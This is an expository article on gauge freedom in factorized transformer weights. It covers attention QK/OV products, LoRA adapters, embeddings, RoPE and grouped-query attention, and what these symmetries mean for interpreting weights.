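# Factorization Gauge Freedom and Canonical Forms for Network Weights

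## Weights that act only through a product

A neural network computes its output from an input and a set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Most weights are stored in matrices. At several points in a modern language model, two matrices are applied in succession with no operation between them, so only their product affects the output. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so two copies of a network can differ in a large share of their weights and still compute the same function.

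This leftover choice is called gauge freedom, a term from physics. It is harmless if you only run the network, but it matters to people who study a trained network's weights, for instance to explain what a component does, compare two networks, or decide which parts to delete. Some of what they find will be true of the function the network computes, and some will depend on which of the equivalent sets of weights training happened to produce.

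### Matrices, rank and singular values

An m × n matrix is a table with m rows and n columns. It represents a linear map that turns a list of n numbers (a vector) into a list of m numbers, each a weighted sum of the inputs. The product BA applies A first, then B. If A maps n numbers to r numbers and B maps those r numbers to m, the output of BA depends on the input only through the r intermediate numbers. The rank of BA, which is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, therefore cannot exceed r. In the cases covered here, r is usually much smaller than m and n, so designers store two thin matrices with r(m + n) numbers in total instead of one large matrix with mn.

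A square matrix G is invertible if some matrix G⁻¹ undoes it, so that GG⁻¹ is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. The invertible r × r matrices form the group GL(r). Orthogonal matrices are the invertible matrices that preserve all lengths and angles, which makes them rotations and reflections. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix G is its transpose Gᵀ, which is G with its rows and columns swapped. A general invertible matrix can also stretch and shear.

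The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as M = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions and the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, all of length one, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of nonnegative singular values. M maps each input direction to the corresponding output direction, scaled by the corresponding singular value. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank of M. Mishra, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *Fixed-rank matrix factorizations and Riemannian low-rank optimization*, include the square root of the singular values in each of two thin factors, M = (UΣ^½)(Σ^½Vᵀ), and note that this is one of infinitely many pairs with the same product.

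### Inserting a matrix and its inverse

Take an m × r matrix B and an r × n matrix A that affect the network only through BA. They form a factor pair with inner dimension r. For any G in GL(r),

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = B(GG⁻¹)A = BA.

Replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A changes the weights but not the network's function. Such a change is called a gauge transformation, and the set of all such transformations is the network's gauge freedom.

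In the smallest case, two stored numbers x and y matter only through their product xy. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *On the analysis of optimization with fixed-rank matrices*, plot the error ½(xy − 1)², which is minimized everywhere on the curve xy = 1. This curve is an orbit, the set of all weight settings reachable from one setting by gauge transformations, which here multiply x by some nonzero g and divide y by g. The product xy is an invariant because it has the same value everywhere on the orbit, whereas x, y and x/y vary. Gauge fixing imposes a condition that removes some or all of the freedom to move along an orbit. The condition |x| = |y| leaves two points of the curve, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and adding x > 0 leaves only (1, 1). Together, the two conditions define a canonical form, a rule that picks one representative from each orbit.

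With matrices the same thing happens in more dimensions. Let

```
B = [2 0]     A = [1 0 0]     G = [1 1]     G⁻¹ = [1 −1]
    [0 1]         [0 3 0]         [0 1]           [0  1]
    [0 0]
```

Then

```
BG = [2 2]    G⁻¹A = [1 −3 0]    (BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA = [2 0 0]
     [0 1]           [0  3 0]                      [0 3 0]
     [0 0]                                         [0 0 0]
```

The product is diag(2, 3, 0) both times, but the factors differ considerably. In B the two columns are perpendicular and the first is longer, with length 2 against 1. In BG the columns are about 27 degrees apart and the second is longer, with length √5 ≈ 2.24 against 2, so ranking the two inner coordinates by column length now gives the opposite order. The first row of A has a nonzero weight only on the first input. After the transformation it also has a weight on the second input, three times as large and with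 the opposite sign. The singular values of the product (3, 2 and 0) stay the same, as do the space of outputs spanned by the columns of B and the space of inputs spanned by the rows of A. Mishra and colleagues trace the freedom to the fact that these two spaces do not depend on the coordinates chosen inside them.

The effect of deleting a coordinate depends on which pair of factors is used. Removing the first column of B and the first row of A turns the product into diag(0, 3, 0), a change of size 2 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its entries). Removing the first coordinate from the transformed pair leaves a product with rows (0, 6, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0), a change of about 6.3. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that, under stated conditions, a suitable G can make the change from such a deletion any size at or above the smallest nonzero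 singular value of BA. That value is 2 here, so the change for the original pair is at the lower limit.

The identity is exact in algebra, but computers store weights with limited precision, so rounding the new entries after a change of basis by a dense G can slightly alter the result. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) therefore separates these changes of basis from strictly equal rewrites.

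Physicists use the word "gauge" where several mathematical descriptions stand for one physical state. For example, the terminals of a battery may sit at 0 and 9 volts or at 100 and 109, depending on where one puts the zero of electric potential, and the current is the same either way. Witten (2017), in *Symmetry and Emergence*, calls gauge symmetries "redundancies in the mathematical description of a physical system", as opposed to properties of the system. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) extends the analogy to attention, noting that physical theories often have fewer observables than parameters and that an attention head has quantities that stay the same in every basis. For weights, "gauge" means only redundancy of description, since a network has no fields or forces for the word to describe.

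### Where a transformer has such products

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, in a form that makes the products explicit. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix W_E gives each token a vector. This is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every later layer reads from and adds to. At the end, an unembedding matrix W_U turns the residual stream into a score for each vocabulary entry as the next token.

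Between the two ends, attention layers alternate with neuron layers. An attention layer has several heads, which move information between tokens. Each head multiplies the residual stream by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K to give every token a query and a key, which are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, and the softmax normalizes these scores into attention weights. The head then uses a third matrix W_V to compute value vectors, adds them up in proportion to the attention weights, and maps the sum back into the residual stream with an output matrix W_O. A neuron layer applies one matrix, then a nonlinear function to each number separately, then a second matrix.

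An attention head's queries, keys and values are only intermediate results. The score between tokens with residual vectors x and y is (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y, so W_Q and W_K affect where the head attends only through the QK product W_QᵀW_K. Attention weights are scalars, so the head can apply W_O before or after the weighted sum with the same result. W_V and W_O therefore affect what the head writes only through the OV product W_O W_V.

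The embedding and unembedding matrices also form a product, outside the attention heads. In a model with no layers, W_U W_E maps the current token to scores for the next token, and larger models keep this term as the direct path from embedding to unembedding. The inner space of this product is the residual stream, which every layer shares, so a change of basis must be applied to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. Normalization can further restrict which changes of basis are allowed.

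The remaining case is the LoRA adapter, which is used in fine-tuning. It freezes a trained weight matrix W and adds a low-rank update BA, giving W + BA, so training adjusts only the two thin factors B and A. A fixed constant usually scales BA, but it does not affect the argument.

| Where | B | A | Inner dimension r | What the product sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | W_Qᵀ | W_K | head dimension | where the head attends |
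| Value-output | W_O | W_V | head dimension | what the head writes |
| Embedding-unembedding | W_U | W_E | width of the residual stream | direct effect of the current token on the next-token scores |
| LoRA adapter | B | A | adapter rank | the change to a frozen matrix |

The freedom remains when a model adds bias terms, which are constants, to its queries and keys. Morrow (2026) checks in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that the scores stay the same as long as the biases undergo the same change of basis as their matrices. The table omits the two matrices of a neuron layer because there is a nonlinear function between them. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that a purely linear pair admits all of GL(r), while a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately allows only reorderings of the neurons and,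 for some functions, rescalings or sign flips.

### How many of the numbers are redundant

A factor pair stores r(m + n) numbers. G has r² entries, which are free except that G must be invertible, and if B has r independent columns, different choices of G always give different factors. The orbit therefore has r² dimensions, and moving along it doesn't change the function. That leaves r(m + n − r) dimensions that do affect the function, which matches the dimension Dong and colleagues give for the set of m × n matrices of rank r. The worked pair stores 12 numbers, of which 4 are redundant, leaving 8. A direct count also gives 8, because a 3 × 3 matrix has nine entries and rank 2 imposes one condition, that the determinant is zero.

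GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, has a residual stream of dimension 768 and heads of dimension 64 (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026, *Interfaces and Modules*). Each query-key pair stores 64 × (768 + 768) = 98,304 numbers, of which 64² = 4,096, or one in 24, are redundant. The same counts hold for each value-output pair. Across the model's 144 heads, both pairs together contain about 1.18 million redundant numbers, just under 1% of the model's 124.4 million weights. Morrow shows that if H heads divide the width of the residual stream evenly, the redundant share of the attention weights is 1/(2H).

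The count applies only when both factors have rank r. LoRA training normally starts with B set to zero, when every A gives the same product, so all of A is redundant. For factors of rank r, *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sets of equivalent adapters as orbits of GL(r). A rank-8 adapter on a 768 × 768 matrix stores 12,288 numbers, of which 64 are redundant.

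These shares are so small that the redundancy matters little for storage. But a head has no specific set of 4,096 idle entries that one could delete, as Morrow also notes, because the redundancy lies in combinations of entries. If a row of B is not entirely zero, some G will set any chosen entry of that row to any nonzero value.

### Claims about coordinates and claims about the model

Suppose a researcher reports that the seventh column of a head's query matrix detects plural nouns. (Many programs store the query matrix with one column per query coordinate, like B in the table.) A gauge transformation can replace that column with a mixture of all 64, and the head still attends to the same tokens with the same weights. The report therefore depends on the coordinates that training happened to produce. It may still be partly true, since the column is a real direction in the residual stream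 and lies in the space from which the head takes its queries, but nothing in the function the head computes distinguishes that direction from the others in the space.

The same objection applies to comparisons between heads. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) discusses work by Ge and colleagues, who compare heads by the cosine between their leading singular vectors in head space and judge the result against randomly drawn unit vectors. Stretching one head's inner coordinates changes the cosine. It also invalidates the baseline, because the random vectors, once stretched, are no longer spread evenly over a sphere. A similar problem arises when one multiplies the key matrices of two heads together and interprets the singular values of the result as angles between their subspaces. Replacing each matrix with an orthonormal basis of its subspace before multiplying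 makes this comparison valid, because a gauge transformation does not change the subspaces, which are sets of directions in the residual stream.

Gradients, like the weights themselves, depend on the choice of factorization. Multiplying a head's query matrix by c and dividing its key matrix by c divides the loss gradient for the query weights by c and multiplies the gradient for the key weights by c. A head's gradient can therefore be arbitrarily large while its behaviour stays the same, which is a problem for methods that, as Kim describes, treat a large gradient as a sign of importance.

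Training could still favour particular coordinates, for instance because common optimizers scale the update of each stored number separately. Whether it does cannot be deduced from the identity (BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA and has to be measured on trained networks.

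## What has been proved about attention heads

The identity (BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA shows that an attention head has some gauge freedom, but does not rule out more. Researchers have now proved that, outside special cases, no subtler change to the weights of a single attention layer preserves every output, even if it alters several heads at once. If such a change existed, even the QK and OV products would depend on which weights training happened to produce. Researchers have also worked out how the freedom shrinks in newer models, which rotate their queries and keys and let several heads share one key matrix.

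### The freedoms of one layer

Write P = W_QᵀW_K for a head's QK product and M = W_O W_V for its OV product, with a subscript h for the head. If a token with residual vector x attends to tokens with residual vectors y₁, y₂ and so on, the layer adds

Σ_h M_h (p_h1 y₁ + p_h2 y₂ + …)

to the residual stream at x. The weights p_h1, p_h2, … are the softmax of the scores xᵀP_h y₁, xᵀP_h y₂, …. (Models usually divide the scores by the square root of the head dimension, a constant that one can absorb into P.)

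Since P_h and M_h are separate products, one can replace W_Q with GᵀW_Q and W_K with G⁻¹W_K for any invertible G, and W_O with W_O F and W_V with F⁻¹W_V for any invertible F. G and F can be chosen independently of each other and of the choices for other heads, so a head of dimension 64 has 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 dimensions of freedom.

The order of the heads is also arbitrary, because the layer adds up their outputs. Swapping two heads leaves the layer's output unchanged as long as each head's four matrices move together. Twelve heads have 12!, or about 479 million, possible orders. Reordering is a discrete change, so it adds nothing to the count of dimensions, but it means that the seventh head of one model need not correspond to the seventh head of another.

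When W_Q and W_K both have rank r, Morrow uses their SVDs to construct an r²-dimensional space of directions in which the QK product does not change to first order. A straight step in such a direction is only approximately a gauge transformation. For example, multiplying W_Q by 1 + ε and W_K by 1 − ε multiplies the product by 1 − ε².

### Biases

With biases on the queries and keys, the score between x and y has four terms:

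(W_Q x + b_Q)ᵀ(W_K y + b_K) = xᵀW_QᵀW_K y + b_QᵀW_K y + xᵀW_Qᵀb_K + b_Qᵀb_K.

The biases must change with their matrices, b_Q to Gᵀb_Q and b_K to G⁻¹b_K. We can treat weights and biases together by appending the number 1 to every residual vector and attaching each bias to its matrix as an extra column. The enlarged matrices are then an ordinary factor pair with the same inner dimension.

The softmax gives the key bias an additional redundancy. Adding the same number c to all of a token's scores multiplies every exponential by eᶜ, and this factor cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. The two terms that contain b_K do not contain y, so for a given x they are the same for every token that x could attend to. They therefore cancel, so b_K can take any value without changing the attention weights, and in exact arithmetic its loss gradient is always zero. The query bias does affect the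 attention weights, because b_QᵀW_K y varies with y and raises the scores of some tokens relative to others whatever x is.

Morrow finds a similar redundancy in the value bias. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so averaging the values leaves b_V unchanged, and the head adds the same vector, W_O b_V, for every input. The layer's output bias can absorb this vector. In a model of GPT-2 Small's width, the key and value biases together contain 1,536 redundant numbers per layer, or 18,432 over 12 layers. That is far fewer than the 1.18 million redundant dimensions in the matrices, but unlike those dimensions, the biases are specific stored numbers that a designer could leave out.

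### Why an ordinary layer has no other freedom

The first proof that the list is complete came from work on neural functional networks, which take the weights of another network as their input. Such a network should treat equivalent weights alike, so its designers need to know exactly which weights are equivalent. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, consider two attention layers with H heads each, no biases and no rotary positions. They assume that

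- the head dimensions are no larger than the width of the residual stream,
- every QK product and every OV product has full rank, meaning the highest rank that the head dimension allows, and
- within each layer, no two heads have the same QK product.

Under these assumptions, the two layers give the same output for every sequence of every length if and only if one can turn the first into the second by reordering its heads and choosing a G and an F for each head. The layer's gauge freedom therefore consists of two copies of GL(r) per head, one for query-key and one for value-output, and the H! orders of the heads.

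One direction is just the cancellation of G with G⁻¹ and of F with F⁻¹. For the other, the main step is to prove that heads with different QK products cannot cancel each other out. Suppose that the outputs of several such heads add up to zero for every input. Take a sequence that contains one token x and N copies of another token y. At x, head h puts a total weight of

w_h = N / (N + exp(xᵀP_h(x − y)))

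on the copies of y and the rest on x itself, so it writes M_h(x + w_h(y − x)). If y = x, the head just writes M_h x. Since the sum is zero for every x, the matrices M_h add up to zero. This removes the x term in the general case and leaves Σ_h w_h M_h(y − x) = 0.

Now choose a vector u for x and a direction v for x − y such that the numbers s_h = uᵀP_h v are all different. This is possible because different matrices P_h define different polynomials in u and v, which can only agree on a thin set. Setting x − y = tv and dividing by constants gives

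Σ_h M_h v / (N + exp(t s_h)) = 0 for every t.

For a suitable N, the functions 1/(N + exp(t s_h)) are linearly independent, meaning that a combination of them is zero for every t only if all its coefficients are zero. Hence M_h v = 0 for every head. This holds for every v in a small open region, and a matrix that sends such a region to zero is itself zero, so every M_h is zero. Heads can therefore cancel only if each one's output is always zero.

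Sequence length matters in this argument because, as Tran and colleagues remark, independence can fail if N is fixed. One can turn this remark into an example with N = 1. Let four heads have QK products P, −P, P′ and −P′ and OV products M, M, −M and −M. For any number a, 1/(1 + eᵃ) + 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) = 1, so on a sequence of two tokens the two heads with M put a combined weight of 1 on the other token. The two heads with −M do the same, so the total output is zero for every pair of tokens. The cancellation fails with three tokens, so someone who tested only two-token prompts could wrongly conclude that this layer is equivalent to an empty one.

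If two layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a layer of 2H heads whose output is always zero. Heads with different QK products cannot cancel each other, so each head in the first layer must have a partner in the second with the same QK and OV products, which fixes the order of the heads.

Suppose BA = B′A′, where all four factors have rank r. The columns of B and B′ both span the output space of the product, so B′ = BG for some invertible G. Then BGA′ = BA. Because B has independent columns, GA′ = A, so A′ = G⁻¹A.

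Tran and colleagues analyse a formula in which every token can attend to the whole sequence. The argument also works for language models, where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. It uses only the output at x, so x can be placed last, where it can attend to every token.

### What the assumptions exclude

Weights drawn at random satisfy the assumptions with probability 1 if the head dimensions are not too large. The exceptions still matter because they include things people look for in trained models, such as dead heads and duplicate heads.

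If two heads have the same QK product, they have the same attention weights on every input. They then multiply the same weighted average by M₁ and M₂, so the layer depends only on M₁ + M₂. Tran and colleagues derive this in general, showing that for each QK product, only the sum of the OV products of the heads that share it affects the output. Adding any matrix to M₁ and subtracting it from M₂ therefore leaves the output unchanged, as long as both results still have rank at most r. An account of what each head writes would describe an arbitrary way of splitting the sum. The two heads are equivalent to a single head with a value dimension of 2r. If M₁ + M₂ has rank 2r, their value-output freedom is GL(2r), which has 4r² dimensions, compared with 2r² for two separate heads. For r = 64, this is 16,384 dimensions instead of 8,192.

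A head whose OV product is zero adds nothing to the output, so its query and key matrices can take any values without changing what the network computes. A partial loss of rank leaves fewer parameters free. For example, if one query coordinate is zero for every token, the corresponding row of W_K never affects a score.

Trained weights will rarely have exactly equal products or exactly deficient rank, but they can come close. The theorem still applies in full when they do, but some changes outside the gauge group then alter the output too little for any practical test to detect. Like the other results in this section, the theorem concerns exact equality and gives no bound on changes that nearly preserve the output.

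### A second proof and a count

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, derive the same group differently, starting from infinitesimal changes. They show that the changes that preserve the function form a space with one r × r matrix per head for query-key and one for value-output. They also prove that equivalent layers must have the same attention weights up to a reordering of the heads, and that the query-key and value-output changes are independent.

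Their result holds when the projection matrices have full column rank and the layer satisfies a condition they call head-wise attention controllability, which, as the name suggests, concerns how far inputs can steer each head's attention. They write the group as a semidirect product, ((GL(d_k))^H × (GL(d_v))^H) ⋊ S_H, where d_k and d_v are the query-key and value dimensions and S_H is the group of head reorderings. This is more precise than the plain product in the 2024 paper because reordering the heads also permutes their matrices.

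Wang and Wang count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a Transformer Base model with 110 million parameters. Such a model normally has 12 layers of 12 heads with head dimension 64, like GPT-2 Small, so the figure agrees with the count for GPT-2 Small, which is 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648.

They also tested pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations from the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, while transformations outside it produced large errors. The first finding confirms that the algebra describes real implementations. The second is weaker evidence, because each failure rules out only the transformation tested. Only the proofs can establish that no valid transformation lies outside the group.

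GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show that adding fixed sinusoidal position vectors to a layer's inputs leaves the gauge group unchanged. The addition shifts each input by a known amount, so two layers agree on all shifted inputs exactly when they agree on all inputs.

### Rotary positions

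Most recent language models use RoPE, which encodes position inside the head. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the plane by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each plane rotates at a different speed. In the standard version with a head dimension of 64, the first plane turns by one radian per token and the last by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian.

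Let R_n be the matrix that performs all the rotations for position n. The score between a query at position m and a key at position n is

(R_m W_Q x)ᵀ(R_n W_K y) = xᵀW_Qᵀ R_{n−m} W_K y,

since rotating back by m steps and forward by n steps amounts to rotating by n − m. The score depends on the distance between the tokens, and a rotation now stands between the two factors. If one replaces W_Q with GᵀW_Q and W_K with G⁻¹W_K, the middle of the expression becomes G R_{n−m} G⁻¹. When W_Q and W_K have rank r, the scores stay the same for all inputs and distances only if G R G⁻¹ = R for every rotation R, or GR = RG. G must commute with all the rotations.

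Stretching a coordinate, which is harmless in an ordinary head, fails this test. In a single plane, let G double the first coordinate and leave the second alone. For a rotation by an angle θ,

```
R = [cos θ  −sin θ]     G R G⁻¹ = [cos θ      −2 sin θ]
    [sin θ   cos θ]               [½ sin θ     cos θ  ]
```

The two matrices agree when θ = 0, so a token's score with itself does not change, but its scores with other tokens generally do.

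The matrices that do commute follow from a classical fact of linear algebra, as *Power law graph attention* (2026) notes. If the planes all turn at different speeds, G cannot mix them. Within each plane it must have the form

```
[a  −b]
[b   a]
```

with a and b not both zero. This is a rotation combined with a uniform scaling, or equivalently multiplication by the complex number a + ib. The remaining freedom is therefore one nonzero complex number per plane. A 64-dimensional head has 32 planes with two real numbers each, so it keeps 64 query-key dimensions of freedom and not 4,096.

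In their 2026 paper, Tran and colleagues prove that no other symmetries remain. They assume that the four matrices of every head have rank r. Each head also has a family of matrices W_QᵀR_k W_K, one for each distance k, and they require that these are nonzero and that no two heads have the same family. At distance zero they use only the symmetric part of the matrix, P, because a token's score with itself, xᵀPx, does not depend on the antisymmetric part.

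The proof again shows that different heads cannot cancel each other. Clearing the softmax denominators turns the condition that the output is always zero into an equation between sums of exponentials with polynomial coefficients, and the proof then applies known results about such sums. The properties of the rotations then give the relation between the factors. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) likewise describes RoPE as reducing each head's query-key freedom from d_k² dimensions to d_k.

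RoPE does not rotate the values, so the value-output freedom remains all of GL(r). A 64-dimensional head with RoPE therefore has 64 dimensions of query-key freedom and 4,096 of value-output freedom. The total of 4,160 is a little over half of what the head has without RoPE.

The smaller group makes some statements about coordinates valid that would be meaningless in an ordinary head. For example, the two rows of W_Q for one plane form a block, and so do the two rows of W_K for the same plane. The product of the two blocks' sizes is invariant, because the scaling cancels between them and a rotation does not change their size. Researchers can therefore use this product to study how strongly a head relies on fast or slow planes. Statements about just one of a plane's two coordinates are still arbitrary, because a gauge transformation can rotate the plane. Angles between whole query vectors are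 also arbitrary, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out, because each plane can have its own scale.

With rotary embeddings, however, the QK product W_QᵀW_K no longer determines where the head attends. Two factor pairs with the same product can give different scores at every distance except zero. The key bias is also no longer redundant if the model adds it before the rotation. It then adds the term (W_Q x + b_Q)ᵀR_{n−m}b_K to the score. This term varies with the key's position n, so it does not cancel in the softmax and can make a head favour tokens at certain distances, whatever those tokens are.

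The count of 64 is correct only if every plane has its own speed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* derives that if m planes share a speed, G can mix them by any invertible m × m complex matrix, which gives 2m² real dimensions of freedom. Coordinates that the model does not rotate keep the freedom of an ordinary head. In a design that rotates only 16 of 64 coordinates, the query-key freedom would be 48² + 16 = 2,320 dimensions, more than half of the original 4,096.

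Two planes can also rotate at nearly equal speeds. In a 64-dimensional head with the standard settings, the rotation angles of the two slowest planes differ by only about 0.04 radians over 1,000 tokens, so some mixtures of the two barely change the scores at such distances. Testing short prompts with some tolerance for error would therefore overestimate the exact freedom of a RoPE head.

The reduction limits practical methods that exploit gauge freedom. *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes a way to store language models at lower numerical precision by first rotating their internal coordinates to make extreme values less extreme. A rotation of a 64-dimensional query-key space has 2,016 free parameters without RoPE but only 32 with it, one angle per plane. Because 32 parameters are too few to suppress the extreme values, the method does not rotate the query-key pair and instead uses the value-output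 freedom, which RoPE does not restrict.

Tran and colleagues also suggest in the 2026 paper that the reduction helps explain why RoPE is popular, because with fewer redundant weights, the same number of parameters describes a larger class of functions. The class can be larger only in dimension, since it leaves out some functions that ordinary heads can compute. A RoPE head cannot reproduce an ordinary head whose scores ignore position, unless all those scores are zero, because the average of the rotations over many distances tends to zero. Morrow makes a related argument about the number of heads, and warns that a design may perform better partly because more of its parameters have an effect. Neither paper tests whether lower redundancy itself improves performance. Tran and colleagues' experiments use the theorem to align separately trained networks.

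### Heads that share a key

While generating text, a language model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. To save space, many models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Each query head still has its own query matrix W_Q and output matrix W_O.

Because the query heads in a group share W_K and W_V, they must also share their gauge transformations. If W_K becomes G⁻¹W_K, every query matrix in the group must become GᵀW_Q with the same G. Likewise, a single F changes the shared W_V and every W_O in the group. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove that there is no other freedom near any setting where all matrices have full rank and no two query heads have the same QK product. They build on the 2024 theorem about ordinary heads, which covers the special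 case of one query head per group. They then use their result to find which quantities stay constant in an idealized form of training.

The theorem covers only weights close to a given setting, so it does not cover reorderings of the heads, which change the weights in a jump. Reordering the query heads within a group, together with their output matrices, still leaves the network's function unchanged, as does exchanging whole groups. Moving a query head to another group generally changes the function, because the head would then use a different key.

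Nguyen and Montúfar do not treat RoPE, although many current models combine it with grouped queries. This case follows from the 2026 theorem of Tran and colleagues. A grouped layer is equivalent to an ordinary one in which each query head has its own copy of the shared key matrix. For a small change of weights that preserves the function, the theorem gives one matrix G per head, which must commute with the rotations. The copies must stay equal and W_K has full rank, so every head in a group must have the same G. Morrow arrives at the corresponding count of one set of r query-key dimensions per group, compared with r² per head in an ordinary layer.

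For a layer with 32 query heads of dimension 64, in 8 groups where the heads share keys, the freedoms are:

| Type of attention | Query-key dimensions | Value-output dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| RoPE | 2,048 | 131,072 |
| Grouped queries | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Grouped queries and RoPE | 512 | 32,768 |

If the residual stream has width 2,048, the ordinary layer stores about 16.8 million attention weights, of which 1.6% are redundant. The layer with grouped queries and RoPE stores about 10.5 million, of which 0.3% are redundant, nearly all of them in the value and output matrices.

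### From one layer to a whole model

A gauge transformation of one layer is always a gauge transformation of the whole model, because the layer's output stays the same for every input. The converse is harder to establish, because two models might compute the same function even though their corresponding layers compute different ones. Nguyen and Montúfar rule this out with a condition they call compositional identifiability, which holds when two versions of a network compute the same function exactly when their corresponding components do. Under this condition, all of the network's continuous freedom comes from the continuous freedoms of its components.

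A transformer need not satisfy this condition. If no later component, including the unembedding, reads a direction of the residual stream, changing what a head writes in that direction does not affect the model's output.

A layer's weights can have extra freedom when its inputs are restricted. The theorems compare layers on all possible inputs, but in GPT-2 each attention layer receives vectors that have passed through layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of their entries. Without the learned scale and shift that follow, the entries of every input would sum to zero, so adding the same number to every entry in one row of W_K would not change any key, although it would generally change the QK product. The scale and shift change the form of this freedom but do not remove it, as long as no entry of the scale is zero.

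Researchers disagree about whether the gauge group of a complete model is fully known. Wang and Wang state that it is the product of the groups of the model's layers. Tran and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that they know of no complete characterization across the layers of a deep model. Their position is safer, because a product of separate groups for each layer omits changes of basis of the residual stream, which they point out act on many layers at once. In models with RMSNorm, a normalization that rescales vectors without subtracting their mean, this change of basis can be any rotation.

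## Embeddings, unembeddings and the basis of the residual stream

The residual stream's basis is harder to change than a single head's because every layer shares the stream. The simplest case is a model with no layers between embedding and unembedding.

### Word embeddings

Word-embedding models such as word2vec and GloVe, which predate transformers, learn a vector for each word and a vector for each context in which words occur. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, write such a model as a matrix U of context vectors and a matrix V of word vectors. The training objective depends on U and V only through their product UV, so replacing them with UC⁻¹ and CV leaves the fit unchanged for any invertible matrix C in GL(d), where d is the dimension of the vectors.

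Researchers usually compare words by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors, but the fit does not determine this cosine. Suppose two words have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving it in every context vector raises the cosine to 0.6. Doing the reverse instead lowers it to −0.6. The fit is the same in all three cases, yet the words look unrelated, similar or opposite. With a general C, any two word vectors that are not parallel can have any cosine between −1 and 1.

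Only rotations, reflections and uniform scalings preserve all cosines. Carrington and colleagues calculate that the remaining freedom, which does change cosines, has d(d+1)/2 − 1 dimensions. For 300-dimensional vectors, that is 45,149 of 90,000 dimensions.

They also measured the effect on two standard tests, which score an embedding by the rank correlation between its cosines and human similarity ratings:

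| Version of the embedding | GloVe, WordSim-353 | word2vec, WordSim-353 | GloVe, SimLex-999 | word2vec, SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0.601 | 0.700 | 0.371 | 0.441 |
| Transformed so that VVᵀ = I | 0.641 | 0.645 | 0.402 | 0.475 |
| Each coordinate rescaled to maximize the score | 0.679 | 0.797 | 0.560 | 0.583 |

The last row shows only how far the score can move while the fit to the text stays the same. It is not evidence of better embeddings, because the researchers fitted 300 scales to the same few hundred ratings they used for scoring. In the middle row, which involves no tuning, word2vec's lead on WordSim-353 shrinks from 0.099 to 0.004, so most of that lead came from the choice of coordinates. Its lead on SimLex-999 hardly changes. The coordinates that training produces do not seem to be random, however. When Carrington and colleagues applied 1,000 random transformations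 to the GloVe vectors, the original vectors scored near the top of the resulting range.

*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) fixes the gauge in a version of word2vec with d-dimensional embeddings. It sets d context vectors equal to the columns of a chosen invertible matrix, which removes all of the GL(d) freedom. Parameter values can then be compared across runs, but cosine similarities still depend on the matrix chosen.

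### Changing the basis of a whole transformer

In a transformer, the layers must change along with the embedding and unembedding matrices. Let S be an invertible d × d matrix that replaces every residual vector x with Sx. For a model with one attention layer and one neuron layer, whose matrices are W_in and W_out, the rule is:

| Weights | Role | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding W_E and any position vectors | write | SW_E, and S times each position vector |
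| W_Q, W_K, W_V | read | W_Q S⁻¹, W_K S⁻¹, W_V S⁻¹ |
| W_O and its bias b_O | write | SW_O, Sb_O |
| W_in | read | W_in S⁻¹ |
| W_out and its bias b_out | write | SW_out, Sb_out |
| Unembedding W_U | read | W_U S⁻¹ |

Following a token through a model without normalization confirms the rule. The stream starts at Sx instead of x. The query is still W_Q S⁻¹Sx = W_Q x, and the keys and values are also unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same. A head that wrote z now writes Sz, and the stream becomes Sx + Sz = S(x + z). The same reasoning applies to the neuron layer and to any further layers, and W_U S⁻¹ cancels the remaining S at the end.

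The entire model must use the same S because of the addition x + z. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, shows that each layer could have its own basis if each connection that carries x past a layer had an extra matrix. These matrices would add as many parameters as the new freedom makes redundant.

A change of basis also alters the QK and OV products, which no gauge transformation inside a head can do. The QK product P becomes S⁻ᵀPS⁻¹, where S⁻ᵀ is the transpose of S⁻¹, and the OV product M becomes SMS⁻¹. The eigenvalues of M survive any such change, but the singular values of P and M generally survive only if S is orthogonal. (Multiplying by the embedding and unembedding matrices on the outside, which gives matrices from vocabulary to vocabulary, cancels S completely.)

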